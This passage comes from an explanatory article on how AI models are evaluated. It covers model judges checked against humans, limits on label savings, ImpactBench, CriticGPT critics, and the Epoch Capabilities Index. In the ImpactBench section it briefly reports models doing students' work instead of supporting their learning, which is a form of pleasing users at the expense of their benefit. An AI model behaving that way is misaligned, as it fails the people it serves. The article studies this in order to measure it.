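4. Test whether the model's figure is higher than the doctor's figure minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the model is, and the researchers suggest 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers.
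5. Repeat the steps for the other doctors, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose the model is closer on 20 of 100 answers, the doctor is closer on 30, and they tie on 50. The model did at least as well as the doctor on 70% of answers, and the doctor did at least as well as the model on 80%. With an allowance of 0.2, the model has to exceed 60%, which it does. But with only 100 answers, the result could be luck (p is about 0.08 before the correction). The same percentages over 200 answers would give a p of about 0.02.

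The allowance lets a model pass even if it is somewhat worse than the person it replaces. Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets, and models passed it on some and failed it on others. Changing the judge's prompt could also change how well the judge did.

Passing the test shows only that the judge model agrees with a particular group of people, whose biases it may share. The result also applies only to answers like those in the sample. A judge that did well on last year's models might miss a new model's subtler mistakes.

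### Why a judge can't save much at the frontier

Evaluators can correct a biased judge by having people grade some of the same answers. They use the judge on everything, measure its average error on the sample that people have graded, and subtract that error from the total:

corrected score = judge's average on all answers + average of (human score − judge's score) on the sample

Suppose an AI judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers. People also check 500 of those answers and approve 72% of them, while the judge approves 79% of the same 500. The judge's rate is 7 percentage points higher than the human rate, so the corrected score for all 10,000 answers is 73%. This correction removes the judge's average bias, but the result is still uncertain because the 7-point estimate comes from a sample of 500.

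In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is grading, no method of correcting its scores with human labels can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

A simple case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and a judge's verdicts are also right 900 times. The judge is most useful if it catches all 100 wrong answers and makes its 100 mistakes by rejecting correct ones. It then rejects 200 answers, half of them wrongly. Its verdicts have a correlation of 0.67 with the truth. With the best possible weighting and unlimited verdicts from the judge, the share of human labels still needed is

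1 − correlation² = 1 / (2 × accuracy)

If a model and the AI judge grading it are both 90% accurate, evaluators still need at least 56% of the ground-truth labels they would need without the judge. If both are 70% accurate, they need at least 71%. This minimum approaches 50% only as both accuracies approach 100%. Dorner and colleagues found that the savings on real data were smaller than the theoretical maximum.

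The limit matters most when a company releases a model that is better than any existing judge, which is when people most want to know how good the model is. Evaluators can avoid the limit by making the judge more accurate than the model. They can give the judge an answer key, a program that runs tests or an expert's checklist, so that it has information the model didn't have when it wrote the answer. The savings can then be larger, but someone has to produce that information.

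### A model judge for effects on people

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues use a model judge to look for behaviour that ordinary benchmarks and quick ratings can miss, such as doing a student's work instead of helping the student learn. The MIT-led project draws on 26 benchmarks to define 809 behaviours, each classed as good or bad for users. It simulates 48,540 conversations between users and ten models, an average of six for each combination of model and behaviour. The judge then decides whether a given behaviour occurred.

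Models showed the desirable behaviours 68.7% of the time and avoided the undesirable ones 53.1% of the time. They did worst at supporting learning. A user who wants a finished essay might still rate such a model highly, so this test can reveal a problem that satisfaction ratings miss.

Experts reviewed some of the judge's decisions, and the majority opinion agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases. The researchers also report Cohen's κ, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

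κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The value of 0.667 implies that guessing would have produced agreement half the time and that the judge achieved two thirds of the possible improvement over chance.

Errors at this rate can noticeably distort the results. If the experts are always right and the judge is equally likely to be wrong in either direction, every measured score moves towards 50%, and the gaps between models shrink by a third. The models' scores for avoiding undesirable behaviour had a spread of 38.6 points, so under these assumptions the true spread would be about 58 points. If the judge is more lenient towards some models than others, it could also rank them in the wrong order.

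The agreement figure doesn't measure whether the simulated users behave like real ones. In the trial of medical chatbots, simulated patients poorly predicted what members of the public did. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also found that the ranking of models changed with the benchmark, the user's age and the weight given to each behaviour. The overall score therefore depends partly on which effects evaluators consider most important.

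### Helping people find mistakes

Another approach keeps human graders but gives them a model that points out possible errors. OpenAI tested this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that wrote criticisms of code. To train it, OpenAI asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe them as a reviewer would. The contractors then compared criticisms of the same code, and OpenAI rewarded the model for writing the kind they preferred.

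*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models trained to critique code caught more bugs than people paid to review it. When people worked with one of these models, CriticGPT, other reviewers preferred their критiques to those of unaided people more than 60% of the time. CriticGPT also described problems that didn't exist. People working with the model made fewer of these false claims than the model did alone, while catching a similar number of bugs.

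False alarms can use up much of the time that a critic saves. Suppose 10 of 100 programs contain a serious bug, and the critic flags 8 of those 10 along with 18 sound programs. Then 18 of its 26 warnings are wrong. A reviewer who accepts every warning will reject more good programs than bad ones. If reviewers learn to distrust the warnings instead, they may overlook a real bug.

OpenAI's later work on automatic code review takes this problem into account. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) describes a reviewer that can search the rest of a project and run the code before commenting. The researchers chose to let it miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time.

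The way an AI assistant presents its help also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), from Google DeepMind, studied people checking factual claims. An AI assistant improved their accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only the search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence also gave better results than using either alone.

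Assistance like this can help judges who miss the difference between two answers. But the critic and the model being graded may have similar weaknesses, especially if the same company trained them on similar data. A reviewer who checks only what the critic flags will then miss the mistakes that the critic misses. Evaluators can test for this by planting known errors in answers and comparing how many of them reviewers find with and without the critic's help.

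### One scale from many benchmarks

When a benchmark saturates, evaluators can switch to a harder one, but the new scores are then hard to compare with the old. The Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks together statistically. It assumes that each model has a single level of ability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability:

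expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (C − D)))

A program finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the published scores at once. In this example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1, with a difficulty of 0 for the easy one and 4 for the hard one.

| Model's ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 73% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 95% |

The easy benchmark barely separates the two best models, but the hard one separates them clearly. Because some models have scores on both, the program can calculate how much harder the second benchmark is. It can then place a new model on the same scale as an old one even if they have no benchmark in common. Epoch rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

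The index has no upper limit, so it can keep rising as long as people keep producing harder benchmarks. If the best models scored close to 100% on every available test, the program could barely distinguish between them.

A single score also hides differences between kinds of ability. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch's Jaeho Lee, gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. When Epoch used only software engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. On mathematics benchmarks, Astra scored 170. A programmer and a mathematician could reasonably choose different models, and the overall ranking depends on how many benchmarks of each kind Epoch includes.

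The scores can also change as new results enter the calculation. By late October 2026, Mantell and Stewart put the same two models at 169 and 166. They also warn that some scores on a cybersecurity version of the index are based on only a few tests.

Combining benchmarks into an index reduces the noise from each one but keeps the faults they share. If most of them use short, self-contained questions, the index mostly reflects performance on such questions. It also doesn't directly measure whether people find a model useful. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index in November 2026, but both were among the six models that failed to meet Epoch's standard for an employee.

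The table matches each method to the cause of divergence that it mainly treats.

| Method | Cause of divergence |
|---|---|
| Expert comparison of real work | Test questions don't resemble what users need |
| Rubrics and checklists | Graders apply different standards or reward a good impression |
| Model judges, checked against people | Human judgements are too few to show small differences |
| Benchmarks of effects on users | Approval in the moment differs from long-term benefit |
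| Models that point out errors | Graders miss subtle mistakes |
| Combined scales | Individual benchmarks saturate |
| Style control | Voters respond to length and formatting |
| Trials with real users | People can't make use of what the model knows |
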